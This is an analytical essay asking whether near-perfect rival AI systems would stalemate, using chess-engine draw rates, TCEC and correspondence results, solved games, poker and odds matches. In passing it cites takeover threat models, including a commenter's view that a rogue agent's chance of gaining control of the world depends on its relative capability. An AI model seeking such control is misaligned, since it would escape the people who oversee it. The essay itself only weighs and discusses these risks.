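# Do capable rivals end in stalemate? Chess engines, draws and competition in the real world

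## The argument from chess engines to rival AI systems

A chess engine is a computer program that plays chess. IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and engines have since improved so much that no human can compete with them. When the strongest engines play each other from balanced positions, most games end in draws. Some people infer from this that rival AI systems will also become unable to beat one another as they grow more capable, whether they are trading shares, directing armies or arguing a case. If that is right, there is much less reason to fear that one company or country will gain a decisive lead in AI.

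Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Chess engines improved until they came close to perfect play.
2. Close to perfect play, engines draw with one another, even when one is somewhat stronger.
3. Rival AI systems will likewise come close to a common ceiling in the abilities that decide conflicts.
4. So a lead in capability will stop deciding conflicts between them.

Parts of the argument appear in forum threads and passing remarks, but it has no standard text and no school of thought behind it. Several of the people who have compared chess with AI at length reject the comparison.

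The argument depends most on premise 3. A capability ceiling is a level of performance at a task that no system can exceed, however intelligent it is. Chess has one because it is a bounded game, meaning that its rules, legal moves and possible results are fixed. It is much less clear whether war or science has one. The conclusion also does not follow from premise 3 alone, because two systems could both reach a ceiling in some contest and still produce a winner every time. The contest might favour whoever moves first, or luck or money might decide the result when skill no longer can.

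### Scoring evenly and playing perfectly

People who say that strong players "converge" may mean either of two things, and the Elo rating system helps to keep them apart. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. If d is one player's rating minus the opponent's, that player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

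where a win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. Take a lead of 100 points. Then 10^(−100/400) is about 0.56, and the expected score is 1/1.56, or 0.64. Over a hundred games the stronger player should collect about 64 points. The formula does not fix how: 64 wins and 36 losses would do it, and so would 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses at all.

When d is zero, the expected score is one half, whether the players are two beginners or two engines. This is the parity claim, that equally strong players score evenly on average. It holds in any game that treats both sides alike, even if every game has a winner, as in tennis.

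The ceiling claim is stronger. It holds that players close enough to perfection reach the game value, the result when both sides play perfectly, even if one of them is still the better player. Most experts think the game value of chess is a draw, though nobody has proved it. The claim depends on the draw margin, which is how large an advantage a player can concede without losing. Once the weaker engine's mistakes all fit within that margin, the stronger engine's better understanding doesn't help it win.

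*Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* (Berg, 2020) compares a large database of human games with nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2,900. Humans with equal ratings drew between 35% and 55% of their games, while equally rated engines drew between 46% and 84%. In both groups, the share of draws rose with the players' rating. A limit on how well chess can be played can explain this rise, but parity cannot, because equal ratings imply an expected score of one half at every level.

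Berg also found that engines rated much higher than their opponents did better than the formula predicts, which fits the argument less well. In his model, an engine rated 3,400 playing white against a 3,200 engine performs as though it were rated another 119 points higher, whereas moving first is normally worth only about 39 points. So a 200-point lead still won games among the engines of 2020.

Frequent draws also distort the ratings. Suppose two engines draw 90% of their games. The better one can win at most the other 10%, for an expected score of 0.55, which the rating formula converts to a lead of about 35 points. Its analysis might be far deeper than its rival's, yet their ratings would barely differ. A narrow rating gap at the top is therefore weak evidence that two engines analyze chess equally well.

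Two AI laboratories that improve at the same speed will have systems that score about evenly against each other, but only until one pulls ahead. This parity does not require a ceiling. A forecast of lasting stalemate does, because it assumes that one system could gain a lead and the lead would make no difference. By contrast, a forum commenter on *The bullseye framework*, an essay about AI risk, holds that a rogue agent's chance of gaining control of the world depends mostly on its capabilities relative to those of other agents, and little on their absolute level. On that view, a lead remains dangerous however capable everyone becomes.

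### Who has drawn lessons from chess

People draw the inference from drawn games to AI systems most openly in forum comments. One commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a 2023 LessWrong post, wrote that they would not be surprised if chess had a threshold of intelligence above which minds nearly always draw, even with a giant gap in intelligence between them. The same commenter thought humans were nowhere near such a threshold in real life, and compared them to a four-year-old playing a third game of chess who keeps forgetting the rules. Another replied that people act in the world under so much uncertainty that greater intelligence helps only on average and over a long time, and might not matter in a single struggle.

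Another commenter applied the argument to AI explicitly. As two Go players approach perfect play, the number of handicap stones needed to level a game between them shrinks towards zero. The commenter asked whether this implied that hostile AI systems would converge too, and argued that being smarter also brings diminishing returns in the real world. The commenter concluded that if extra intelligence stops helping, the side with more armed robots wins, so the result is not a stalemate. These are questions and guesses from a discussion, not a developed theory, but the last step exposes a real weakness in the argument, because something else may decide a conflict when capability no longer does.

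Jon Edwards won the 32nd World Correspondence Chess Championship, a form of chess whose rules permit engines. In Edwards (2023), *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he reports that strong events now regularly end without a single win, and he treats his game as an early warning for other occupations. He expects accountants, doctors, lawyers and taxi drivers to find their professions under stress within a decade, because the tools that changed correspondence chess have counterparts in most disciplines. His concern is the human practitioner, whose own skill counts for less once every competitor can afford the same engine and databases, rather than conflict between AI systems. Most of the work he lists also lacks the direct opposition of a chess game, since one doctor's correct diagnosis, for example, does not cancel another's.

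In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (Understanding AI, November 2023), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that chess has misled people. Chess has simple, deterministic rules and no hidden information, so better algorithms and more computing power can always make an engine stronger. Most important tasks depend at least as much on knowledge, and knowledge of one subject is little use in another. A physics student who has reached the frontier after 20 textbooks will not become superhuman by reading 180 more, because they mostly repeat what she knows. To learn more, someone has to run experiments, as Thomas Edison did when he tried 1,600 materials for a light-bulb filament.

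Lee concludes that there will be many AI systems with different strengths, none able to take over the world, in an economy not too different from today's. This is similar to the conclusion of the chess argument, but he reaches it by denying that conflicts resemble chess. He also leaves plenty of room for some systems to lead in particular fields. For example, he expects the best system for designing rockets to belong to a rocket company or its partner, because they have the relevant knowledge. His expectation that performance on many tasks would level off around the human level is less convincing, because a system that can run its own experiments is not limited to what people have already written down.

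A reader's comment under the essay disputes its contrast between chess and the real world. The tree of possible chess games is far too large to search in full, so chess engines also depend on rules of thumb learned from experience. The AI system AlphaStar outperformed almost all humans at StarCraft, a video game in which players cannot see everything their opponents do, which suggests that hidden information does not guarantee protection against a superior player.

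*AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, an essay by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, grants that AI systems will surpass people in many technical fields but argues that this gives them less of an advantage in strategy that spans years. Barak and Edelman compare such strategy to weather forecasting. A sophisticated forecast is much better than a crude one for the next few days, but its errors grow until the best model does no better than a simple rule of thumb. They expect the same for companies and countries, where many unpredictable agents interact, so an AI engineer would be far more useful than an AI chief executive. They add that the opponents in any real conflict would be humans with AI tools of their own, unlike a person playing alone against a chess engine. They foresee continued conflict and competition, with advanced technology on all sides and no single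 dominant system.

Barak and Edelman draw part of their evidence from Swedish army entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with 250 or more employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and doctors about 1.2, though the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman take this as a sign that long-range decisions depend less on the ability to process information. But the scores cover only people whom firms appointed from within the ordinary human range, so they are little guide to what a mind far outside that range could do in the job.

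Their essay does describe a ceiling of a kind, but it comes from unpredictability, while play is still far from perfect. Competition at that ceiling is a gamble, which someone can win, so it is unlikely to lead to stalemate. And if the advantage in engineering, hacking and research is as large as they allow, a rival could build a commanding position through many short tasks without outplanning anyone.

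Arvind Narayanan, also a computer scientist, sorts tasks by what limits human performance. The slides for his *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) use chess as the example for computational limits, writing for limits intrinsic to the task, and medical research for limits of knowledge. He argues that most tasks are not like chess. If he is right about writing, rival systems could reach a ceiling there quite soon, for a reason unrelated to chess engines. A reply on LessWrong, *AI is not normal technology*, uses the history of chess against him, as a parallel for how well his argument may hold up over time. Ed Felten, another computer scientist, has made an argument from the trend in engines' Elo ratings that bears on whether ceilings exist at all.

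### What the argument takes from chess

The argument relies on six features of chess that its users seldom spell out. Later sections test each of them against real competition.

- The rules are fixed. Nobody can add a piece or widen the board in the middle of a game. Barak and Edelman point out that an engine in training can also go back to an earlier position and try a different move, which no one can do in the real world.
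- The two sides start with equal forces, apart from White's first move. Real rivals seldom do, and large inequalities can swamp skill. In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, an amateur with an estimated rating of 1,100 won nine games out of ten against the engine Stockfish 14 after removing its queen before the start. That result has aged badly as evidence about intelligence, because Stockfish plays as if its opponent will find the best replies. LeelaQueenOdds, an engine trained specifically to play without its queen, beats much stronger amateurs.
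- Both players have full information. Each sees the whole board, so neither can build up forces in secret or bluff about what it has.
- One player's gain equals the other's loss. Two countries at war can both end up poorer, and two that avoid a war can both come out ahead.
- The rules allow a drawn result. A player who is ahead but cannot force checkmate gets the same half point as the opponent. A contract that must go to one of two bidders has no equivalent.
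- The prize does not grow with the margin of victory. A win by a single pawn scores the same as a rout, and the pieces return to their starting squares before the next game, so the winner carries no captured material forward.

A commenter under *When do brains beat brawn in chess* adds turn-taking to the list. An engine that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponent still has to wait for its opponent to move, while in most conflicts outside chess the faster side can keep acting.

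## Why strong chess engines draw

Chess games end in draws more often as the players improve, because small mistakes usually don't lose a game and good players make few large ones. Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, wrote that all experts of his day accepted a draw as the result of correct play, yet 15 of the 20 games in his 1886 title match had a winner. In Magnus Carlsen's five title matches, fewer than a quarter of the slow games had a winner, according to *Lengthy Correspondence* (The Spectator Australia, 2022), which attributes the difference to skill rather than style.

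Engines have gone much further in the same direction. A better engine may lose its advantage as this happens, or keep it but stop winning, depending on how mistakes affect results.

### The draw margin

If chess is a draw with perfect play, as most experts think, a player can lose only by making a move that turns a drawn position into a lost one. A single slip is rarely enough. More often a player makes several slight errors, each leaving the position drawn but harder to defend, until no move can save the draw.

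Chess has a wide draw margin because even a large advantage may not be enough to force checkmate. For example, a king and a bishop cannot checkmate a lone king. A player in trouble can aim for stalemate, where the side to move has no legal move but is not in check. Players can also draw by reaching the same position three times, or by playing 50 moves each without a capture or a pawn move.

The evaluations of Stockfish, which has won most of the major recent engine competitions, give a rough idea of how wide the margin is. Engines express an advantage as a number that used to stand for pawns. Stockfish's developers now scale it so that 1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent in games of about a minute a side. At 0.00, the chance of a draw is close to 100%, and the developers expect it to get closer as engines improve.

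A simple model shows what this does to a better player's results. Add up both players' errors over a game, and suppose that someone wins only if the difference exceeds a margin m. Let the difference favour the better player by μ on average, and let it vary from game to game along a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Then

chance of winning = Φ((μ − m)/σ)

chance of losing = Φ((−μ − m)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from its centre. Take m = 1, μ = 0.2 and σ = 1. The better player wins 21% of games, loses 12% and draws the rest, for a score of 55%. Now make both players twice as accurate, so that μ and σ halve while the margin stays put. The better player wins 3.6%, loses 1.4% and draws 95%, for a score of 51%.

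These numbers are invented, and real errors may not follow a bell curve. But the ratio of the weaker player's errors to the stronger player's is the same in both cases. In the second, the score is closer to 50%, even though the better player's wins per loss rise from 1.8 to 2.6.

### Doubling the thinking time

Engine testers can create a known difference in strength by matching an engine against a copy of itself that has more time per move. The chess programmer Ed Schröder ran a large set of such matches in October 2021 and presented the results to other engine developers in *Pre-release study about draw rates and diminishing returns* (Schröder, 2021). Stockfish 14, then the newest version, gained 38 Elo points from two seconds a move instead of one. With 16 seconds against eight, it gained only 24, and draws rose from 84.1% to 89.2%. Fruit 2.1, an older engine rated about 1,000 points lower,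 gained 121 points from its first doubling of time and drew only 39.2% of those games.

The side with 16 seconds scored only 53.4%, but it won more than four games for each one it lost. Draws made up 89.2% of the games and contributed 44.6 percentage points to its score. Wins contributed the other 8.8, which leaves 2.0% of games as losses. The same calculation for two seconds against one gives 13.4% wins and 2.6% losses, or about five wins per loss. From the shorter time limit to the longer one, the rating gain therefore fell by more than a third, while the ratio of wins to losses changed little.

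That comparison rests on very few decisive games. Schröder's totals imply that the match at eight against 16 seconds had 250 games, with 22 wins and 5 losses, so the true ratio of wins to losses could be below two to one or above ten to one. The match at four against eight seconds also does not fit the pattern, with a gain of only 15 points.

*Useful data*, a collection of measurements by the Stockfish project, reports a much larger test. Stockfish 17, from 2024, had one minute per game plus 0.6 seconds a move, and Stockfish 14 had eight times as long. The engines started from balanced openings and played each opening twice, swapping colours. Almost 92% of the 35,840 pairs of games finished level. Stockfish 17 won 2,169 of the other pairs and lost 722, a ratio of three to one, but so many pairs were level that it came out only 7 Elo points ahead. Measuring that lead properly took more than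 70,000 games.

In *Doubling of time control*, a forum discussion, a tester extrapolated results from 2016 to estimate the rating at which the engine Komodo would gain nothing from double the time and would draw every game against itself. The estimate was 3,700 to 3,800. Stockfish 14 was rated about 3,700 on the list that Schröder used and still gained from extra time, although ratings from different lists are not strictly comparable.

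With slower games and better hardware, almost every game does end in a draw. Mark Young, another tester, gave one copy of Stockfish 14 an hour per game and the other five minutes, on a computer running 32 threads. The first 16 games were all draws. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helped develop Komodo, replied to Schröder that the starting position would determine the results of such experiments. He expected nearly every game from a level position to be a draw. If one side began half a pawn ahead, he expected the copy with more time to win many of the games in which it had the better side and draw the others. Schröder tried something similar with Dragon 2.5, a later version of Komodo, starting from gambits. The copy with 12 times as long won three of the eight games and lost none.

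### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players have days to consider a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation lets them consult engines. In the first world championship final, which began in 1950, 26% of the games were drawn, according to a table from the Correspondence Chess League of America. The share passed half in the 16th final, which started in 1999, and reached 93% in the 30th, which ended in 2019.

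Hans Berliner won the fifth final with 12 more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won the 32nd with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards recounts that he recently checked his old games with modern engines and found serious mistakes in almost all of them. Only 17 of the 136 games in the 32nd final were decisive, and even that count overstates how often one player outplayed another. The player who finished last lost 13 of the 17. A commenter in the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champio* ran some of those losses through Stockfish and found the final positions even, so the player may have had to stop for other reasons.

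One of Edwards's draws in that final shows how the rules can cancel an advantage. Against Sergey Osipov, he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make his opponent advance a single pawn. He believed he could force it forward once more and then win with an attack. But the plan needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and Osipov could have claimed a draw after 50. Edwards tried something else, and the game was drawn anyway. His belief that the original plan would have won is unproven.

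No one won a game on the board in the 33rd final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025. There were 126 draws, and the other ten games went to the opponents of Aleksandr Dronov, a former champion who died during the event. Tani (2025) told the ICCF in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* that ten players shared the title. The 34th final started in December 2024. By August 2026 the players had finished 54% of the games, "unfortunately all in draws!", as Tani (2026) wrote in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

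These results don't prove that a stronger engine cannot beat a weaker one in slow play, because the finalists mostly have the same engine. Uski (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, joked that 17 versions of Stockfish were playing each other. Equal players should score evenly in any case, but these players do so by drawing, which means that their errors are almost never large enough to lose a game. A lead in computing power may no longer help either. Uski thought that one finalist was running his engine on two server processors with 256 threads between them, but that finalist drew every game except the one against Dronov, as did the nine others who shared the title.

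### Openings with an advantage built in

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) is an online competition in which the two best engines of each season play a 100-game match called the superfinal. Most of the games would be draws if they started from balanced openings, so the organisers choose starting positions in which one side is already better. The engines play each position twice, once from each side, to keep the match fair.

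For season 28, the opening expert Jeroen Noomen chose 50 positions evaluated at around 1.00, nearly all between 0.90 and 1.10. Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025) describes them as on the edge between a win and a draw. In the model above, the defender starts with the draw margin already used up. A tiny error by the defender then loses the game, and one by the attacker allows a draw.

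The results of selected superfinals show that the method works. The wins, draws and losses come from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

| Season | Date | Runner-up | Stockfish's wins | Draws | Stockfish's losses | Runner-up's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2018–19 | Leela | 10 | 81 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 18 | 2020 | Leela | 23 | 61 | 16 | 46.5 |
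| 21 | 2021 | Leela | 19 | 74 | 7 | 44 |
| 25 | 2023 | Leela | 27 | 50 | 23 | 48 |
| 27 | 2024–25 | Leela | 35 | 47 | 18 | 41.5 |
| 28 | 2025 | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 | 42.5 |
| 29 | 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 41 |

Draws fell from 81 to 36 while the engines kept getting stronger. Chessdom called the Stockfish of season 28 palpably stronger than its predecessor and said this happens every season. If the draw rate depended only on strength, it would have risen. In these matches, the rate depends mainly on the openings that Noomen and his colleagues choose.

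Season 20 came close to a controlled experiment, because Noomen arranged the openings from the most balanced to the least. After 70 games Stockfish and Leela had won five each. Stockfish then won nine of the last 30 games and lost three. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who annotated the match, credits Stockfish with being better both at converting good positions and at holding bad ones. In *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*, he recalls that a similar late surge had decided season 19. Twelve decisive games are a small sample, but they suggest a difference in strength that the score after 70 games did not show.

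An engine may win from such an opening only because it had the better side, though. If each engine wins with the advantage, the pair is level, and the two wins are no better evidence of relative strength than two draws would be. Chessdom's *Computer chess* reports that Stockfish lost nine games in season 22 without losing a pair. In season 28, it won five of the first ten pairs while Leela won none, according to *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). One of Stockfish's later wins came when Leela ran out of time in a drawn position.

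The pairs also show that the gap at the top has not closed. Uri Blass, replying to Uski (2026) in *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, listed the losers' scores in past superfinals. In the matches Stockfish won from season 9 onwards, the loser scored between 40 and 49.5 points out of 100, and the season 29 loser scored 41, near the bottom of that range. Sharper openings probably account for part of the wide margin in season 29, but they cannot put one of two equal engines ahead, since both engines play both sides of each opening.

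### Changing the rules

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) changed the rules of chess rather than the openings. AlphaZero is a program by the AI company DeepMind that learns a board game by playing against itself, with no human examples. The researchers trained it from scratch on ordinary chess and nine variants. One variant bans castling, the move that shelters the king behind its pawns. Another, called Torpedo, lets pawns advance two squares from anywhere on the board, and a third counts forcing stalemate as a win. Under each set of rules, AlphaZero played 10,000 games against itself at one second a move and 1,000 at one minute a move.

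Draws became more common with the longer thinking time under all ten sets of rules. Torpedo, a milder form of Torpedo, chess without castling and chess where stalemate counts as a win had the fewest draws at both speeds. Draws were most common when pawns could move only one square at a time or could step backwards, which helps a defender cover weak points.

White's average score also moved towards 50% in every case. It fell from 51.8% to 50.8% in ordinary chess, from 53.3% to 51.3% without castling, and from 56.8% to 54.0% in Torpedo. A score of 54% means that White won eight more games than Black in every hundred, so even at a minute a move, at most 92% of the Torpedo games were draws.

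Tomašev and colleagues suggest that all ten games are probably draws with perfect play and that some are harder to play well. This fits the only evidence they cite from human play, a 2020 no-castling tournament in Chennai where 89% of the games had a winner. People found the unfamiliar game hard and made large errors. But AlphaZero always played an equal opponent, so its games don't show how much a better player would gain under each set of rules.

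The stalemate variant bears most directly on scoring because it changes only the result of a stalemate, from half a point each to a full point for the side that delivers it. Some drawn endgames become wins, so a smaller advantage is enough to win. Stalemates made up 37.2% of AlphaZero's wins in this variant, but that figure overstates the effect because AlphaZero often chose stalemate when it could have given checkmate.

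### What the draws hide and what is really lost

The Stockfish project's measurements can distinguish a lead hidden by draws from one that has shrunk. The developers played Stockfish 17 against Stockfish 14 with equal time, at two speeds and from two sets of openings. Besides the usual rating difference, they calculated one from pairs of games. They counted the pairs each engine won, giving double weight to pairs in which it won both games, and multiplied the logarithm of the ratio by 100. In the slower games from balanced openings, the weighted count was 14,671 to 131, a ratio of 112 to one, or 205 points.

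| Stockfish 17's lead over Stockfish 14 | 10 seconds a game | 60 seconds a game |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, balanced openings | 108 | 72 |
| Elo, unbalanced openings | 165 | 164 |
| Pair measure, balanced openings | 155 | 205 |
| Pair measure, unbalanced openings | 185 | 221 |
| Extra time Stockfish 14 needs to play level | about 6 times | about 16 times |

Both engines also get a little extra time for each move. With more time to think, the newer engine's lead in ordinary Elo fell by a third in games from balanced openings and barely changed in games from unbalanced ones. The pair measure rose with both sets of openings, so by that measure the newer engine was further ahead in the slower games, even where its ordinary Elo lead shrank.

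Engine programmers had suspected this for years. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, one argued that the shrinking gain from extra time could be an artefact of the rising draw rate, and another reported that the decline was much smaller when he left out draws. In *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, Kaufman argues that ratings based only on wins and losses do not contract with longer thinking time and may even expand.

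An example from Stockfish's developers shows how much an engine's measured lead can depend on whether draws are counted. They call a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws a convincing victory. The winner's score of 58.5% converts to a lead of about 60 Elo points. Without the draws, it won 19 of 21 games, which converts to about 390 points. Rating lists publish the first figure, but neither is the engine's true superiority.

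Some of the convergence is still real. The developers also measured how much 20% more thinking time improved successive versions of Stockfish in very fast games. The gain fell from 38 Elo points for Stockfish 7 to about 25 for Stockfish 15. The decline was almost the same from balanced and unbalanced openings, so draws from level positions cannot be the main reason for it. A strong engine already finds most of the right moves, so extra computation changes fewer of its decisions. The factor of 16 in the table therefore partly reflects how little the additional time helps Stockfish 14.

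So a fixed amount of extra computing adds less skill than it used to, but a better engine is still clearly better. In balanced games, though, it often can't turn its advantage into wins. With equal time at the slower speed, Stockfish 17 failed to win about 62% of its pairs against Stockfish 14 from balanced openings, but only about 15% from unbalanced ones. TCEC's organisers put the weaker engine in positions where it has no margin for error. Nobody does that in a correspondence final, so a player who starts level can hold out against a better one by avoiding large errors.

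## What near-perfect play produces in other games

Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, but many other games are not. Zermelo's theorem, named after the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published on the subject in 1913, applies to finite games in which two players take turns, both see everything and chance plays no part. In any such game, either the first player can force a win, the second player can, or each can force at least a draw. If the rules don't allow draws, one of the players can always force a win.

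The usual proof works backwards from the end of the game. Each final position is a win, a draw or a loss for the player whose turn it is. Earlier positions then get their labels from later ones:

- A position is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position.
- It is a draw if no move does that, but at least one leaves a drawn position.
- It is a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position.

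The label the starting position finally receives is the game value, the result two perfect players get in every game. This value depends on the rules, and the proof gives no reason to expect a draw. Finding the value for a particular game can take decades of computing.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove who should win a game without knowing the winning strategy. A "weak" solution also gives a strategy that achieves the game's value (its result under perfect play) from the starting position, and a "strong" solution covers every legal position. Skilled play alone can only suggest what the value is.

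### Proven draws

Checkers ends in a draw when both sides play perfectly. *Checkers is solved* (Schaeffer, Burch et al., 2007) proved this by labelling all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces as wins, losses or draws, then searching forward from the start until the necessary lines ended in positions with known results. The work produced a program that cannot lose. Grandmasters had expected a draw for decades, and Marion Tinsley, the best human player, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Tournament players find the normal starting position boring, so organisers pick the first three moves at random, much as TCEC chooses unbalanced openings for chess engines.

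*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) reports that Othello is also a draw with perfect play. Players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. Takizawa's proof required solving about 1.5 billion positions with 36 squares still empty. He acknowledges that a hardware fault could have caused an error, but most of the calculations ran on machines with error-correcting memory, and he thinks it extremely unlikely that any error would change the result.

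The two draws differ in how much room they leave for mistakes. A chess player who loses a pawn can often still draw. In Othello, whoever has more discs at the end wins, so a player who finishes with 31 discs to the opponent's 33 loses. From a drawn position, any move that worsens the final count by even one disc loses if the opponent replies perfectly. Strong but imperfect Othello programs could therefore keep beating each other at a level of accuracy that would produce mostly draws in chess.

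Even in a game proven to be a draw, a player who can't find the drawing moves can lose. Nine Men's Morris, an old board game, is also a draw with perfect play, but *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program that ranks drawn positions by how hard they are for an opponent to draw. When it steered towards one type of ending, its opponents almost always made a mistake on the way and lost. Takizawa's Othello program can't do this. It never loses, but he doesn't guarantee that it will take advantage of a blunder. So two programs can both guarantee at least a draw and still differ in how often they beat weaker opponents.

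### Games that one side wins

In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six high, and the first to line up four wins. Allen and Allis independently proved in 1988 that the first player can always win. In *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, Böck (2025) computed a table covering every position, which took 47 hours on a single processor core. The first player should start in the centre. If the second player resists for as long as possible, the winning disc is the 41st of a possible 42.

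The second player in that game makes no mistakes and still loses every time. The players are equally skilled, and the only difference is who goes first. If they swap places after each game, they split the wins evenly over a series, but no single game ends in stalemate. In a conflict that happens only once, the two sides can't swap places to even the result.

Hex is a first-player win too, though nobody can yet play it perfectly on a full-sized board. Each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board of hexagons, and the geometry rules out a draw. John Nash proved the result by contradiction. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, and if the strategy calls for the space it already occupies, the first player can place another anywhere. The first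 player would then win, which contradicts the assumption. The proof doesn't provide a winning strategy. Researchers have solved boards up to 10×10, but *Quixo Is Solved* (2020) reports that a winning strategy for the original 11×11 board was still missing.

Nobody has solved Go on a full-sized board, so there is no proof of who wins with perfect play. But its scoring shows how much a small change in the rules can matter. Black moves first, which is an advantage, so White receives compensation points called komi, usually 6.5 or 7.5. The half point prevents ties. Suppose that perfect play would leave Black exactly seven points ahead before komi is added. Black would then win every perfect game with komi of 6.5, lose every one with 7.5, and draw every one with exactly 7, even though the players' skill is the same in each case.

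With a half point in the komi, then, no setting is fair between perfect players. Komi can balance the chances only while both sides still make mistakes. As they improve, Go should become less even for the two colours, where chess becomes more drawn. (Strong Go programs are still some way from perfect, since opponents have found ways to exploit them.)

Shogi, or Japanese chess, is also unsolved. Draws are uncommon because players can return captured pieces to the board as their own, so games rarely reach the endings with few pieces in which a chess player who is behind can often still draw. Top engines appear to do better when they move first. This is only weak evidence that the first player can force a win, because White also scored slightly above half in AlphaZero's games of ordinary chess, which is probably a draw with perfect play.

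### Poker

Zermelo's theorem doesn't apply to poker, where players hide their cards and chance decides the deal. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers such games if there are two players and one's gain is the other's loss. The game still has a value, but it is the average result of perfect play over many games, and individual results can vary.

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2015 paper, reports very close to perfect play in a two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. The program, Cepheus, played against itself for 68.5 days on about 4,800 processor cores. After each round, it shifted its strategy towards the choices that would have done better. The final strategy has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand, which means that the strongest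 possible opponent would win that much more on average against it than against perfect play.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because nobody could reliably detect such a small flaw by playing. They imagine someone who plays the ideal counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. After those 61 million or so hands, Cepheus would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of being ahead.

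With perfect play, the dealer wins an average of between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The result of a single hand varies far more, with a standard deviation of about five big blinds. If two perfect players take turns dealing, neither has an advantage, but after 10,000 hands the standard deviation of each player's winnings is about 500 big blinds. One of them will usually be well ahead, so equal skill doesn't produce a stalemate.

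The dealer's advantage is also large compared with differences in skill. Visitors to the Cepheus website played against the near-perfect program for two years. The best fifth of the regular players, who weren't necessarily professionals, lost 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand while taking turns as dealer. If they had always been the dealer, they would have roughly broken even, assuming that they play equally well in both positions.

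### Starting with more

Chess players call an unequal start "odds". The amateur who beat Stockfish 14 nine times out of ten with an extra queen also tried smaller odds. With two extra bishops, the amateur won two of the first four games and estimated a win rate of about half. An extra rook is nominally worth only one point less than two bishops, but with it the amateur lost about 20 games before drawing one and needed roughly 30 more to win one, a rate of about 2%. The amateur couldn't win with an extra knight.

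The extra queen worked because the amateur kept exchanging pieces. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points, the amateur began with 39 points against Stockfish's 30. Exchanging all the bishops and knights leaves 27 against 18, which raises the advantage from 30% to 50%. It also leaves Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook is harder to use this way because it starts in the corner and often joins the game late. By then Stockfish had usually won back most of the material.

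Engines trained for odds games, like LeelaQueenOdds, do far better in them than Stockfish. Leela's developers first gave the engine a setting called contempt, which makes it play as though its opponent were weaker. They then trained separate neural networks for particular odds, which were much stronger still, according to the forum post *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games in which Leela started without a rook against players with an average rating of 2,166. The humans had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move. Leela played at blitz speed, with up to 12 games running at once on a home computer. It won 18 games, drew eight and lost five. In each of the five losses, the human player's accuracy was at least 97%, as scored by the chess site Lichess.

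Leela also does well without a rook against the world's best players when they have little time. In blitz games against identified grandmasters from the top 50, mostly with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, it won 39, drew 11 and lost nine. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest blitz players, had an extra rook and also the first move in eight of his 14 games. He still lost the match 9.5 to 4.5, according to the forum post *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*.

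In March 2026, Larry Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) names several grandmasters who tried and failed. Jeffery Xiong lost on his first day but eventually won the prize with a total score of 20 to 14.

From the two sets of rook-odds games, the Leela Chess Zero project estimates that humans play about 600 rating points better in a 90-minute game than in blitz. The project also estimates that in slow games Leela is level with a player rated about 2,400 when it starts without a rook, and with one rated about 2,600 when it starts without a knight.

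All these wins depend on human mistakes. A player who starts a rook down, however well trained, should lose to a perfect opponent. The odds networks have learned to keep a game complicated until a person goes wrong. Their results are good evidence that a large lead in skill can overcome a large lead in material, but an extra rook has a quite different effect between two players who hardly ever make mistakes.

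### How much of a head start is enough

Kaufman has estimated that an extra knight makes up for a rating gap of about 1,000 points if the weaker player is rated close to 2,400, about 600 points at 1,800, and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old. The knight is worth more to stronger players because a master can keep it and win with it, while children lose pieces so often that starting with an extra one hardly matters.

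The earlier model of draws in chess, with its draw margin m, average advantage μ and spread σ, can show what happens as play improves further. Now give the weaker player a head start of a. That player's chance of winning becomes

chance of winning = Φ((a − μ − m)/σ)

To win 90% of games, the weaker player needs

a = m + μ + 1.28σ

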